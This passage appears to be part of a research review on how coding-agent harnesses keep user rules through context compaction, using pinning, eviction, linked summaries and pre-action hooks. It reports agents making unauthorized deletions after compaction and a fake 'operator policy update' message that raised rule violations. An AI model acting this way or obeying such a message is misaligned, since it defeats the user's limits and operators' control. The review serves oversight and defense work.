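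A program that skips the length check can hide the loss of rules. In 1.4% of the corpus's configurations, rules and procedures made up more than 40% of the content. When shortening these to half their original length, TypeCompact reported 28% as unsafe and kept every rule in the others. Without the check, the same runs appeared to keep every rule but dropped an average of 57% of them.

The published results at smaller sizes don't quite match the algorithm, which stops whenever the protected lines don't fit and so shouldn't produce partial results. When the target was a quarter of the original length, TypeCompact kept 95% of the rules and 71% of the procedures. At a tenth, it kept 80% and 47%. The tested version probably favored rules over procedures when space ran out, or the scoring cut off the text that exceeded the budget.

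When the record's budget is below the minimum needed for the protected lines, the harness can raise the budget, accept losing some of those lines, or divide the record. Zerhoudi and colleagues divide it by topic and copy each rule into every part where it applies. If the developer's project had separate parts for the build, the database and deployment, the ban on changing the payments folder would have to appear in any part whose work might touch it. In a test on 200 configurations, dividing by topic alone left a part without a rule that applied to it in 40% of configurations, and dividing by length did so in 93%. Copying the rules eliminated the problem and made the text 14.5% longer on average, although most configurations needed no extra text and one more than tripled in length.

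An instance that loads one part must search for the rest. Zerhoudi and colleagues therefore have the search return every applicable rule before it ranks anything by relevance. With 50 results, this found 100% of the applicable rules, compared with 91% for an ordinary search by meaning. The perfect score follows largely from the design, because a rule counted as applicable if its topic tag matched the query's, and the search used the same tags to choose which rules to return. The search might not return an untagged or mislabeled rule.

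Santos-Grueiro reaches similar conclusions from replays of real agent sessions. Rules in a protected part of the context survived however full the context became, while rules stored as ordinary history disappeared, became weaker or survived only because the harness exceeded its limit. Santos-Grueiro recommends reserving space for rules, checking before each model call that the complete set fits, and stopping if it doesn't. That set tends to be larger than necessary because the harness doesn't know which action the model will choose, so it has to include every rule that might apply.

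### Removing finished work without rewriting it

Instead of summarizing, Semenov and Dorofeev's method removes finished pieces of work from the history and leaves the remaining text unchanged. The successor can then read its predecessor's unfinished reasoning in the original words, including the reason for a decision. Because no model rewrites this text, none can soften a rule or turn a guess into a fact in the process.

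With eviction, the successor inherits all of the unfinished work and none of the finished work, whereas a summary gives it a little of everything. The episode in which the connection setting crashed the shop would count as finished, so evicting it would also remove the warning against trying that setting again. A rule the developer stated during finished work is also at risk, unless the harness treats it separately.

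In the *CliffCompaction* experiment, agents reread files more when their record had visible gaps than when it had been summarized, but rereading helps only with information they can find again.

### Summaries that point back to the log

A harness can also keep its summaries and make the original text easy to reach. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Lossy to Verified*, built a system called TierMem that stores the full history in pages of about 1,000 tokens, which never change. Each summary contains links to the pages it came from. When a question arrives, the system follows these steps:

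1. It retrieves the most relevant summaries.
2. A small model, the router, decides whether they contain enough evidence to answer.
3. If they do, the system answers from the summaries. If not, it opens the linked pages and, when necessary, searches the rest of the log in a limited number of steps.
4. It can then save the details it found as new summaries, with links to the pages that support them.

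One test question asked which books Joanna had recommended to Nate. The summaries mentioned a fantasy series but not its title, so the router sent the question to the log.

On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, the system got the following results:

| Source of the answer | Accuracy | Input tokens per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | 260 | 1.2 seconds |
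| Router chooses | 85.1% | 3,980 | 6.8 seconds |
| Full log every time | 87.3% | 7,398 | 17.2 seconds |

Zhu and colleagues report that the router uses 54% fewer tokens than using the full log every time, but this leaves out the 584 tokens that the router reads. Including them, the saving is 46%. On LongMemEval, a harder benchmark, the router closed less of the accuracy gap between summaries and the full log. Accuracy was 67.8% with summaries, 75.2% with the router and 80.8% with the full log.

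Replacing the links with keyword search modestly lowered accuracy on questions sent to the log, from 81.7% to 77.5%. The router was the weaker component. It recognized only 72% of the questions that needed the log and answered some of the others from summaries that merely mentioned the right topic.

The payments rule would be even harder. The question about Joanna's books names the missing information, so the router can notice that the title is absent. On the third day, the successor would ask how to fix a failing test, and a summary of the shop's code could seem to answer that completely. Zhu and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which a summary reduces a severe peanut allergy to "dietary preferences", though someone who asks whether a snack is safe at least gives the system a reason to check.

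Saving the details that the system finds in the log also favors whatever users ask about. Once a question brings back a fact, every later instance can find it more easily, but a rule that nobody asks about stays in the log. Over three passes through the same 1,540 questions, the number that the system answered from summaries rose from 932 to 1,245, while accuracy stayed at about 85%.

*Structured Distillation for Personalized Agent Memory* (Lewis, 2026) uses short summaries only as an index. For each exchange between a developer and Claude Code, a model writes one or two sentences about what they accomplished and adds one distinguishing detail. Each entry averages 38 tokens, compared with 371 for the exchange, and points to the original conversation on disk. The entries for a thousand exchanges take up about 39,000 tokens, which fits in a single context window. The agent searches the entries,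 but the search returns the original text.

Searching these entries worked almost as well as searching everything. Lewis scored searches by how near the top of the results the first useful one appeared, where 1 means always first and 0.5 means typically second. The best search scored 0.717 on the entries and 0.745 on the full text. Using the entries hurt keyword searches more than searches by meaning, because the entries omit most of an exchange's rare words. Combining a keyword search of the full text with a search of the entries by meaning gave the best result, 0.759. The conversations and the messages behind the test queries all came from one developer's sessions with the agent, so results for other people may differ.

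The simplest approach is to write the whole history to disk and tell the successor where to find it. Salle and colleagues tried this, and it did not raise task scores, though those scores wouldn't measure whether the log had kept any rules from being lost. A successor still has to know what to look for. The developer's harness could make relevant entries easier to find by having each instance search the log for a folder's name before editing anything in that folder.

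### What exact copying leaves unsolved

Every method that protects rules must first recognize them. Chen excludes implicit rules from pinning because the harness needs a sentence it can quote. Wang and colleagues' extractor is told to skip background facts that don't imply a rule for the agent, so it would probably skip "the auditors are working in the payments folder this week". A classifier that looks for possible harm might catch that sentence, but only if it could predict that editing the folder would disrupt the auditors.

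A quotation can also lose its meaning when the text around it disappears. If the developer writes "leave that folder alone", the harness can preserve her words exactly while the summary drops the message that identified the folder. Santos-Grueiro calls this misbinding, where the rule remains visible but applies to the wrong thing. The extractor's one-sentence version should reduce the risk, since the model that writes it is also given the agent's previous reply.

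A protected rule is hard to correct. If the extractor turns the developer's ban into "do not modify any folder without permission", every successor will receive the mistake word for word, whereas a summarizer might have dropped it. A correct rule can also become outdated. Suppose the developer writes on the fourth day, "go ahead and convert payments now". The list might still forbid the change, because the extractor skips instructions that apply only to the current task, and Wang and colleagues describe how it adds rules and avoids duplicates but not how it removes old rules. An outdated ban makes the agent ask an unnecessary question, but an outdated permission, such as "you can email customers directly", could do more damage.

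If the conversation can override pinned rules, a false update can override them too. In one of Chen's tests, a message that falsely claimed to be a policy update from the operator raised violations with pinning from zero to 17%. Labeling the pinned rule as impossible to override reduced this to 10%, but would presumably also make an agent more likely to ignore a genuine update. Chen concludes that operators need a way to change rules outside the conversation. The developer has one if she alone can edit the file that holds the rules.

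Finally, a successor may not follow a rule it has received. In Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, agents still made unauthorized deletions in 13 of 100 sessions when the user's instruction was repeated after compaction. The high compliance figures for pinning and the extractor come from a single decision soon after the rule appears. As the successor works, text accumulates after the rule, which can weaken the rule's influence. A harness could insert the rules more often than once per compaction, which would add only 47 tokens per rule each time.

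Santos-Grueiro recommends that a program also check each action before the agent carries it out. The program needs the rule in a structured form that states who may do what, to which object and under what conditions. Claude Code's hooks can run such checks. A hook that rejects edits to the payments folder would work even if every summary had dropped the developer's sentence. This check is easy to write because each edit names a file. A program can't as easily check "keep the new code readable", so that instruction still depends on the successor receiving and following it.
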